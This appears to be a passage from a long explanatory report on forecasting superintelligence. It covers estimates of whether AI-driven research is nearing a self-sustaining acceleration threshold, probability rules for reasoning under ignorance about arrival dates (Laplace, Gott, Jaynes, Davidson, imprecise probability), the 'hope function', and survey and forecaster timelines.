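| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
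| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Increase in productivity from using Claude | About fourfold | Anthropic's staff, in a survey |
| Increase in productivity from using AI | 1.4-fold to twofold | Technical workers, in a METR survey |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power used for AI programming | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |

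The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, for which the company had its own models rate the work. Even if the figure is accurate, having AI do that share instantly while people did the rest at their old speed would only cut the total time to 74% of what it was, making progress 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest of the work, or smaller, because AI probably took over the easiest work first.

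Measurements of the speed of progress are mixed. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, because the jump in its capabilities index around the Mythos model was temporary. Naam's comparison also suggests that progress on real research is slower than METR's tasks imply. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled seems to conflict with both findings, although the low end of its range, 1.3 times, hardly does.

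Doubling the speed of research would bring superintelligence closer, but it would not show that an explosion had begun. If AI provides that doubling once and then adds nothing more, progress continues at the new pace. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough that the next improvement comes sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, tried to calculate how close the loop is to that point. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains its own acceleration if the result is greater than 1:

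return to research × research productivity gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software

They set the first quantity to 1 because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they estimate that an AI gains 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when its software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. The loop therefore requires each extra ECI point to make research at least 15% more productive, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

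To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on engineers' productivity in early 2025, with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. Anthropic's models improved by about 16 ECI points in that time, so the gain was 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

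The fourfold gain is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The gains in METR's survey would come to only 2% to 4% per point. But an average over more than a year hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think each additional point now adds more than it used to.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, although different data give almost the same result. Using Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain from algorithms would raise the return to research to 1.6, and using their conversion from computing power to ECI points would lower the third quantity to 3.9. Together these figures give a threshold of 16%. But two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" in a July 2026 research note for METR, and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

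Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that it may never do so.

### A critical point for AI research

If the loop has a threshold, it may resemble the critical point of the Chicago pile. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that self-amplifying improvement begins when the feedback becomes strong enough, rather than when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. Forecasters could then track a number with a known threshold of 1. Before full automation, that number would be the product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate, and afterward it would be *r*.

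Nobody outside the AI companies can track this number the way Fermi's team tracked theirs, because the companies do not publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Better data would narrow the estimates and might let forecasters predict when the loop would become self-sustaining.

That would still be a different date from the arrival of superintelligence. Ordinary research and more chips might be enough for developers to reach superintelligence without crossing the threshold. Developers could also cross it without reaching superintelligence, because the loop needs AI to improve only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as making algorithms more efficient, well before it does on other work. Ord argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI better than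 people at everything. He compares a newly trained superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would need six months to twenty years to learn a senior job, depending on the job.

The threshold also gives no information about how long the acceleration will last. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows when such frictions will set in. Suppose superintelligence requires software a billion times as efficient as today's, running on the same chips. If *r* stays at 1.2 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI reaches superintelligence in 40 months, including 22 months for the first hundredfold improvement. But if *r* falls to 0.8 after that hundredfold improvement, the remaining improvement takes more than fifty years.

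## Does ignorance make near and distant dates equally likely?

The strong form of the argument from an unknown distance is that superintelligence is as likely to arrive in the next twelve months as in the fiftieth year from now. The obvious defence is the principle of indifference, an old rule of probability theory under which possibilities are equally likely if you have no reason to favour any of them. Under this rule, someone who knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors gives each door a probability of one third.

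Treating every option as equally likely works for doors because there is a fixed number of them and only one sensible way to count them. Possible dates have no fixed number, and there is more than one sensible way to count them.

### An even spread needs a deadline

Because the future has no last year, giving every year the same positive probability, however small, would make the probabilities add up to infinity instead of 1. Statisticians call such distributions improper, and Mayo (2021), in *Mayo Casualties of O-Bayesianism and Williamson response*, points out that they may not be probabilities.

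A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing a last possible year. With a limit of 100 years, each year gets a 1% chance. With a limit of 10,000 years, each gets 0.01%, and the chance of arrival within fifty years falls from 50% to 0.5%. The result therefore depends on the limit, and somebody who knows nothing about the date has no basis for choosing one.

An even spread also requires the forecaster to become more confident that superintelligence will arrive in the next year each time a year passes without it. With a limit of 100 years, the chance of arrival in the first year is 1%. After fifty years without superintelligence, only fifty possible years remain, so the chance for the next one is 2%. By the hundredth year it is 100%. This growing confidence makes sense for a parcel that a shop has promised by Friday, but not for a project of unknown difficulty. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative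 priors over AI timelines*, accordingly recommends an even spread only to forecasters who know a point by which AI will very probably have succeeded.

### The answer depends on what you count

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is one half if you pick the chord's distance from the centre at random, one third if you pick its end points, and one quarter if you pick its midpoint. Treating every possibility as equally likely therefore gives no single answer, because the result depends on how you pick the chord.

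The same thing happens with arrival dates. Suppose researchers have exactly 100 steps left to superintelligence and will complete between 2 and 100 steps a year, at a steady but unknown speed. They will then finish in one to fifty years. A forecaster who knows nothing more could treat every arrival time in that range as equally likely, which gives about a 2% chance that they finish within two years. The same forecaster could instead treat every speed as equally likely, which gives about a 51% chance, because any speed of at least 50 steps a year is enough.

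A prior is the probability distribution a person holds before looking at the evidence. Mayo writes that about twenty years ago statisticians gave up the search for truly uninformative priors, because a prior that looks uninformative about one quantity can be informative about another. In the example, an even spread over speeds amounts to a strong opinion about dates.

### Reasoning from the years already spent

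Two well-known rules start from a fact instead of pure ignorance. Researchers founded the field of AI at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956 and have not built a superintelligence in the 70 years since.

The older rule comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that it rises each day with the same unknown probability, and he treated every value of that probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

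For AI, each year counts as a trial, and 70 trials have failed. The chance that the next one fails as well is 71/72, and the chance that the next ten all fail is:

71/72 × 72/73 × ... × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 0.88

Laplace's rule therefore gives superintelligence about a 12% chance of arriving within ten years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a similar argument in 1993. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he had no reason to think he was seeing it at a special moment. So there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of its existence, when between a quarter and three quarters of its time had passed. In that case it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit.

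If today is a random moment in the search for superintelligence, the same reasoning gives a 50% chance that the search will last between 23 and 210 more years. Gott's 95% interval is much wider, from less than two years to more than 2,700. After *n* years of searching, the chance of success within the next *t* years is *t* / (*n* + *t*). With *n* = 70 and *t* = 10, this is 10/80, or 12.5%. This result almost matches Laplace's because his rule becomes Gott's formula when the trials are very short.

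The agreement doesn't make 12% reliable, since both rules depend on when the search began. Davidson lists other possible starting points, including 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols, and 2000, when a computer as powerful as the brain first cost less than a billion dollars. Gott's formula gives a 2.6% chance for the next ten years if the search began in 1650, and 28% if it began in 2000.

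These rules also leave out ordinary knowledge. In Davidson's example, someone sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for another month. Most buildings last far longer, and anyone who knows this should ignore the rule.

Even the idea of a random moment is ambiguous. In a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, a reader points out that many more people are interested in AI dates near the end of the search than at the start. If their number grows exponentially, a person chosen at random from among them should expect to be about one doubling away from the end. Davidson's preferred source on the growth of the field found that the number of AI papers rose by 11.4% a year, doubling about every six and a half years. If interest in AI dates grew at that pace, the median arrival time would be about six and a half years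 away, compared with 70 years in Gott's original version.

Changing the unit from years to computing power has an even larger effect. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a year from now, the compute used up to today will be only a tenth of all the compute used by then. If the compute used up to today is equally likely to be any fraction of the total that superintelligence requires, there is a 90% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year, compared with 1.4% when the same reasoning is applied to calendar years.

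A forecaster could instead spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra's evolution anchor, 10<sup>41</sup> operations, is 15 orders of magnitude above recent training runs. If each of these is equally likely to be the one that suffices, and developers advance by one a year, the chance of reaching superintelligence is about 7% in each of the next 15 years. This calculation also has a deadline, because it assumes that as much computation as evolution used will certainly be enough and that effective compute will keep growing tenfold a year until then.

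### Equal chances for every doubling

The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a way to choose between such answers. If you know nothing about how long something will take, your beliefs should not change when somebody measures the wait in months or decades instead of years. The distribution that meets this condition gives the same probability to every doubling of the waiting time, and statisticians call it log-uniform. There are seven doublings between one year and 128 years, so each gets one seventh:

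| Time until arrival | Probability | Average probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 years | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 2–4 years | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| 4–8 years | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| 8–16 years | 14.3% | 1.8% |
| 16–32 years | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| 32–64 years | 14.3% | 0.45% |
| 64–128 years | 14.3% | 0.22% |

Here, arrival between one and two years from now is as likely as arrival between 64 and 128 years from now. Someone who says that near and distant dates are equally plausible may mean something like this, which is a coherent belief. But the second period is 64 times as long, so a single year in it is on average one sixty-fourth as likely as the year in the first.

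A log-uniform distribution needs a limit at both ends, because a waiting time can be halved forever as well as doubled. The table sets the shortest possible wait at one year, so it leaves out the next twelve months. If the minimum is one month, the next twelve months get a probability of 34%. If it is one day, they get 55%. Few people who say they have no idea when superintelligence will arrive would give the coming year probabilities that high.

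Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, propose a related distribution that needs no such limits, because it starts from the time already spent. They apply it to a different event, the moment when researchers will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs. MIRI's *New Paper*, which introduces their work, compares this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off. They use a Pareto distribution, and justify it partly by Laplace's rule and partly by an argument about units like Jaynes's. After *n* years without the event, the chance of going another *t* years without it is:

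(*n* / (*n* + *t*))<sup>*α*</sup>

If *α* is 1, this is Gott's formula, and after 70 years it gives a 12.5% chance that the remaining distance will become clear within the next ten years. If *α* is 0.5, the chance is 6.5%. The argument about units cannot settle which value is right.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The statistician Gelman (2012) writes in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics my reactions to Senn* that conventional flat priors miss a lot and that real prior information can give better results. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy tries to supply such information for AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the cost of a human. He asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and have since heard only how much time, labour and computing power have gone into AI, and that nobody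 has built AGI.

Laplace's rule does badly on this question. Applied in 1956 with one-year trials, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials.

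Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's imaginary trials with others that make early success less likely. In his framework, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

1 / (*N* + *n* / *v*)

- 1/*N* is the first-trial probability, the chance that the very first trial succeeds.
- *n* is the number of trials that have failed so far.
- *v* is the number of imaginary successes, which he calls virtual successes. The fewer there are, the faster failures lower the estimate.

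Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. After 70 failed years, it gives a 1/72 chance of success in the next year. Davidson's central choice is an *N* of 300 with the same *v*, which gives 1/370. He also considers a *v* of 0.5 plausible. Far along in the search, *v* has the same role as *α* in the Pareto formula.

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimates it from four groups of comparable cases:

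| Comparable cases | Reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | In his list of 11 successes, the median time was 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Of ten such technologies, he expects fewer than 0.5 to succeed within ten years | Below 1/100 |
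| Technologies that transformed work and society | He assumes that this has happened twice in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians prove a small share of the open ones each year | About 1/170 |

He considers all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. His central value of 1/300 means AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in the first hundred years of research. These cases were chosen with AGI in mind, and he notes that the first group would be less relevant to superintelligence.

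A trial need not be a year. Davidson also counts each 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI, and each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude that AGI requires. Both quantities have been growing quickly, so many trials fit into each year. The next table gives his estimates, made at the end of 2020, of the chance of AGI by 2036:

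| Unit of a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson then averages over the different versions, giving some initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Overall, he estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

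Computing power has since grown faster than he assumed. His central scenario implies a largest training run of about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 2036. Developers have already passed 10<sup>26</sup>, and if the largest runs keep growing about fourfold a year, they will reach his 2036 figure in roughly three years. The trials he spread over sixteen years would then end by about 2029, so the version based on computing power puts more probability on the next few years than it does in his table.

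### How many steps remain

Davidson deliberately leaves out any estimate of how far AI has come. To see how much this could matter, he tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each of which follows Laplace's rule. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 20% if one achievement was still missing after 2020, 4% if two were, and 0.8% if three were. With three missing, the chance would rise to 22% by 2120.

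So knowing whether one achievement is missing or three would change the near-term estimate by a factor of 25, which is more than the range in Davidson's final answer. When he leaves the number of missing achievements open, the estimates from the versions with several steps soon come within a factor of two of the simple version's estimate, because they allow that only one step might be left.

The assumption of independence exaggerates the effect. If AGI required a thousand achievements and researchers had already managed 997 of them, then under this assumption those successes would be no evidence that the remaining three were close. In practice, a method that solves many problems often helps with the next one.

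A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report, calls the prior useless, arguing that nobody can say what the first trial was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. Davidson replies that a forecaster can do without trials and treat the curve the framework produces as a distribution over the total effort AGI will take. He expects other reasonable curves with similar inputs to change the result by less than a factor of two. This answers the objection about trials, but the inputs still rest on his judgement of which past technologies resemble AGI.

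Another reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* says the same prior should then apply to other long-sought technologies, such as mind reading. Davidson used this to check his own numbers. If ten such projects each had a high chance of success, we should expect a revolutionary invention every few years. He therefore caps the first-trial probability at about 1/100, though he has little confidence in the exact figure.

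The most important limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that his prior excludes all evidence about what AI systems can do, which some people consider the best evidence available. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gave much higher odds than the prior, with about a 50% chance by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. His odds differ partly because he was forecasting a different target, transformative AI, but he also used evidence that Davidson had set aside.

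### How long conjectures take to prove

Mathematical conjectures are a useful comparison because mathematicians rarely know how far they are from a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years to prove, and for most of that time nobody could have said how much work remained.

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020), the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. The share still open falls nearly exponentially, halving about every 117 years. An open conjecture therefore has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in a given year, or 5.8% over ten years.

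Under an exponential curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as one proposed yesterday, whereas Laplace's and Gott's rules would make the old one much less likely to be. If superintelligence behaved like these conjectures, forecasters could learn nothing about the next ten years from 70 years of failure.

The data have several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody has proved it, which would make proofs look quicker than they are. They may also remember conjectures because they were unusually hard, which would make proofs look slower. Few of the conjectures in the data stayed open for centuries, so the tail of the curve is especially uncertain. Bergal suggests using the results only to the extent that open problems in AI resemble problems in mathematics, and Davidson considers them the least informative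 of his four groups. Building superintelligence may require factories and money as well as ideas.

A constant chance per year is also realistic only if mathematicians keep working at about the same pace, which AI is now changing. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying amounts of human help, solved more than half of the research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. According to Scientific American, language models have also helped mathematicians with open questions left by Paul Erdős, mostly by searching the literature. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input. The half-life of 117 years was measured on human mathematicians, so it may be far too long for the problems that remain.

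### Refusing to give a single number

Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that a person who knows this little should not state a single probability. In the theory of imprecise probability, the person instead holds a set of distributions that fit the evidence and answers questions with a range of probabilities.

The statistician Peter Walley developed a version that, like Laplace's rule, adds two imaginary trials to the record. Laplace counted one as a success and one as a failure, but Walley leaves open how much of the two counts as success. After 70 years without success, the chance of superintelligence next year is then between 0 and 2.8% (2/72), and the chance within ten years is between 0 and 23%.

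Judging two dates equally likely is different from having no idea which is more likely. If superintelligence were exactly as likely to arrive in the next year as in the fiftieth, it would have to be more likely to arrive in the fiftieth or fifty-first year than in the next. But someone with no idea how to compare the next year with the fiftieth would probably find the comparison no easier after adding the fifty-first, so they have not judged the original two chances equal.

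A range of probabilities can still show which of two dates is more likely if all the distributions behind it agree on the order. In Walley's version, every distribution that gives superintelligence any chance makes it more likely to arrive in the next year than in the fiftieth, so the person can rank the two years without knowing either probability. A wider set might include some distributions that reverse the order, and then the person could not rank them.

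Imprecision has drawbacks, starting with the need to choose a range. If Walley allowed one imaginary trial instead of two, the highest chance for next year would fall from 2.8% to 1.4%. Allowing every possible distribution would avoid this choice but make learning impossible. Whatever happened, the set would include distributions that fit it equally well but predicted anything from arrival next year to no arrival for a thousand years.

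The philosopher Adam Elga raised another problem in 2010. Suppose one bet wins you $15 if superintelligence arrives by 2050 and loses you $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet wins you $15 if it doesn't arrive by then and loses you $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your probability for arrival by 2050 ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet looks bad at one end of the range, so you may turn down one and then the other. Someone with any single probability would accept at least one. Defenders of imprecise probability have proposed rules to prevent this, such as planning for both offers in advance, but none of these rules follows from the range alone.

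### What "equally plausible" can mean

The strong claim compares single years, and most of the distributions above disagree with it:

| Assumption | Next year | Fiftieth year | Within fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the next 100 years | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Gott's argument, in years since 1956 | 1.4% | 0.49% | 42% |
| Gott's argument, in effective compute | 90% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
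| Even over 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute | 6.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Even over doublings, from one month to 128 years | 34% | 0.28% | 87% |
| Davidson's central value, in calendar years | 0.27% | 0.21% | 12% |
| Proof times of conjectures | 0.59% | 0.44% | 26% |

Only the even spread makes the two years equally likely, and it depends on a deadline that nobody knows. Davidson's calendar-year version and the conjectures come fairly close, because they give each year a small chance that hardly changes over time. But they also imply a 74% to 88% chance that superintelligence takes more than fifty years. Defending the strong claim this way therefore means concluding that superintelligence is probably far off, which requires evidence about how hard it is to build.

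The next year could also be less likely than a later one. These calculations leave out what current AI can do, and a forecaster who thinks it still lacks important abilities has good reason to lower the probability for the next year or two. The yearly probability would then rise before it fell, and the next year and the fiftieth might happen to be equally likely. That equality would come from what the forecaster knew about AI, and a new model could change it within months.

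In everyday speech, "equally plausible" often means only that neither date would be astonishing, and the evidence supports this weak form of the argument. The phrase can also mean that the next few years combined are as likely as several later decades combined, which is reasonable for someone unsure of even the order of magnitude of the wait. Ord's forecast for transformative AI, for example, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He gives the first three years an average of about 3.3% each, and the years between the median and the far end of the interval about 0.45% each. Even with an interval almost a century wide, he considers a near year about seven times as likely as a distant one.

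## How forecasts change while the target is not reached

Each year that passes without superintelligence is evidence about when it will arrive. This evidence can raise both the chance that superintelligence arrives in the following year and the chance that it takes many decades. It can also move a forecaster's median date later every year, even if the original forecast was reasonable.

### A letter in one of eight drawers

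Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe someone looking for a letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and the letter is equally likely to be in any of them, so each drawer starts with a 10% chance. If *L* is the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, *n* is the number of drawers and *i* is the number already found empty, then:

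chance that it is in the next drawer = *L* / (*n* − *iL*)

chance that it is anywhere in the desk = (*n* − *i*)*L* / (*n* − *iL*)

| Empty drawers so far | In the next drawer | In the desk | Somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% | 22% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 67% |

If a letter is equally likely to be in any of a desk's ten drawers, and two of them are locked, a searcher who has opened seven empty drawers should be much more hopeful about the next drawer than at the start, but much less hopeful about finding the letter at all. Three drawers remain, each equally likely to hold the letter, and the searcher can open only one of them. The chance that the next drawer holds the letter has risen from 10% to about 33%, while the chance of finding the letter at all has fallen from 80% to about 33%.

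Most people find this difficult. Falk and colleagues tested 61 students in Massachusetts, and none of those asked to give numbers for the desk got them right. Many assumed that one of the probabilities stayed the same, perhaps because statistics courses teach that earlier coin flips don't affect later ones. When the researchers described the two locked drawers to another group, a third of the answers were correct.

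People sometimes have the right intuitions without calculating the probabilities. A geneticist told the researchers about a morning when his dean had said he might call between ten and eleven. By half past ten, the geneticist thought the call was less likely to come at all, but he was also more nervous about starting on the next bottle of fruit flies, which would wake up and escape if the phone interrupted him.

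### Applying the example to AI

The LessWrong post *hope function* applies the desk problem to AI by imagining that we check every year whether it has arrived. The comparison is closer if each drawer stands for a tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that scaling up present methods will produce superintelligence within eight more such increases, each equally likely to be the one that suffices. The other 20% is the chance that superintelligence needs an idea nobody has had yet.

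At the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers open one drawer a year. If four years pass without superintelligence, the chance of reaching it in the fifth rises from 10% to 17%, and the chance that scaling will not be enough rises from 20% to 33%. The forecaster then has more reason both to prepare for superintelligence within a year and to expect a wait of decades.

The 17% is a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in the next period if it has not happened yet. It depends on how fast developers increase computing power. Wiblin expects this growth to slow around 2030, when the AI industry will already be using a huge share of the world's new chips and memory. If each tenfold increase then took three years instead of one, the forecaster would spread the 17% over three years, at about 6% a year. The annual hazard rate would fall by about two thirds even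 though the forecaster's view of the remaining distance had not changed.

For the same reason, forecasters can become less certain as time passes. In replies to readers of its blog, the AI Futures Project says it generally expects its uncertainty to shrink as data come in, but its uncertainty may grow if arrival starts to look later. It expects computing power and the number of researchers to be growing more slowly in those later years, so the same range of difficulty will span more years.

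The near-term hazard rises only if failed attempts rule something out. They may not, since an existing model might be able to do much more with better tools. Falk and colleagues suggest a version of the desk search in which the searcher can overlook the letter. If the searcher misses it half the time when looking in the right drawer, then after seven unsuccessful drawers there is still a 69% chance that the letter is in the desk. The chance of finding it in the last drawer is only 8%, up from 5% for the first.

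In another version, a professor forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time. After seven failures, her chance of finding the letter on the next attempt has fallen from 10% to 8%. The search for a missing idea may be more like this, because one failed project rarely shows that an approach will never work. So years of scaling without success can raise the chance of reaching superintelligence soon, while years of failing to find a new idea probably lower it.

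### Why a median can move later every year

A year without superintelligence removes probability only from dates before the median, so the median must move later to keep half of the remaining probability on each side.

To put dates on the desk example, suppose that the eight drawers are the years 2027 to 2034, with a 10% chance each, and that the forecaster spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the forty years after that. The forecaster learns nothing except that superintelligence has not arrived:

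| End of year | Chance of arrival in the next year | Chance of arrival after 2034 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 20% | End of 2031 |
| 2028 | 12.5% | 25% | End of 2032 |
| 2030 | 17% | 33% | End of 2033 |
| 2032 | 25% | 50% | End of 2034 |
| 2033 | 33% | 67% | End of 2044 |
| 2034 | 2.5% | 100% | End of 2054 |

The median date shifts later by three years over the first six years, and by another twenty over the next two. Every one of these medians follows from the original forecast, though somebody who saw only the medians might conclude that the forecaster kept making the same mistake or had panicked in 2033.

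A simple formula gives the speed at which the median recedes:

years of movement per year = *p*<sub>now</sub> / (2 × *p*<sub>median</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>now</sub> is the probability that the forecast gives to the current year, and *p*<sub>median</sub> is the probability it gives to a year near the median. When the current year passes without arrival, the early half loses *p*<sub>now</sub>, and the median moves later past half that much probability to make the two halves equal again. If the two years have the same probability, the median moves half a year. If the hazard rate is constant, the median moves exactly one year every year, so the target always seems equally far away. With a long, thin tail, the median can move much faster, as it does in 2034.

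A better check on the forecaster is the probability of arrival by a fixed date. At the end of 2026, the forecaster gives an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2034. There is a 10% chance that it arrives during 2027, which would raise this figure to 100%, and a 90% chance that it does not, which would lower the figure to 78%. The figure will therefore probably fall slightly, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 80%. A forecaster who expects the figure to fall on average should lower it immediately.

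The passing of time without superintelligence can never by itself move a forecast's median arrival date earlier. Forecasters who move their dates earlier must have learned something else, changed their minds about old evidence or started answering a different question.

### What forecasters are asked

The best-known surveys cover different milestones, sometimes under the same name. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts, which surveys thousands of AI researchers, uses the same term for a much harder milestone, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

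Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about the first general AI system, which must also pass a robotics test. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts when most of them will agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as AI that is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It asks the same question of superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

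*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later. The review says that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology, but respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, because jobs consist of tasks. The two dates therefore cannot be decades apart in a consistent forecast, so much of the gap must come from the wording of the questions.

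Even with a single definition, the way AI Impacts framed the question changed the answers by ten to fifteen years. Respondents gave earlier dates when asked what year the chance would reach 50% than when asked what the chance was within a given number of years.

The choice of respondents also matters, though it mattered less in Müller and Bostrom's survey. People who had attended a conference on AGI gave a median of 2040, while the other three groups gave medians of 2048 to 2050. Medians can also hide disagreement. The survey's overall median was 2040, but its mean was 2081, because some respondents chose dates centuries away and nobody could choose a date in the past.

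### How the dates have moved

The 2026 panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The latest Metaculus figures come from the Metaculus question list in July 2026, and the earlier Metaculus dates come from *If Anyone Builds It*.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Target | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 2040 | 27 |
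| 2021 | Metaculus | General AI | 2049 | 28 |
| 2022 | Metaculus | General AI | 2037 | 15 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts survey | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | Metaculus | General AI | 2033 | 10 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts survey | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 93 |
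| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 4 |
| Early 2026 | Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 12 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | 21 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | 2 |
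| July 2026 | Metaculus | General AI | October 2032 | 6 |

None of these rows gives a date for superintelligence as DeepMind defines it. Müller and Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from their milestone to superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would take two years or less and a 75% chance that it would take thirty years or less. That respondent was almost as uncertain about the length of this step as about the date of the milestone.

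The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts give an 80% chance. They therefore give AGI a roughly 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and their median without that assumption would be later. The panel's demanding definition probably explains much of the gap between its forecast and Metaculus's, but the two groups also seem to disagree about how fast AI will progress.

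### Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions

A full distribution contains much more information than a median. Early in 2026, Forethought published Ord's distribution for transformative AI alongside Kokotajlo's for expert-level AI. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's distribution had a similar shape but was wider, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years.

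Ord divided Kokotajlo's distribution into American presidential terms. In the table, the last column turns these figures, and Ord's own, into an average yearly hazard rate, the chance of arrival in a year if AI has not arrived before:

| Forecaster | Period | Probability | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 11% |
| Kokotajlo | January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 15% |
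| Kokotajlo | January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 10% |
| Kokotajlo | Later | 24% | – |
| Ord | First three years | 10% | 3% |
| Ord | Fourth and fifth years | 10% | 6% |
| Ord | Sixth year to 2038 | 30% | 6% |
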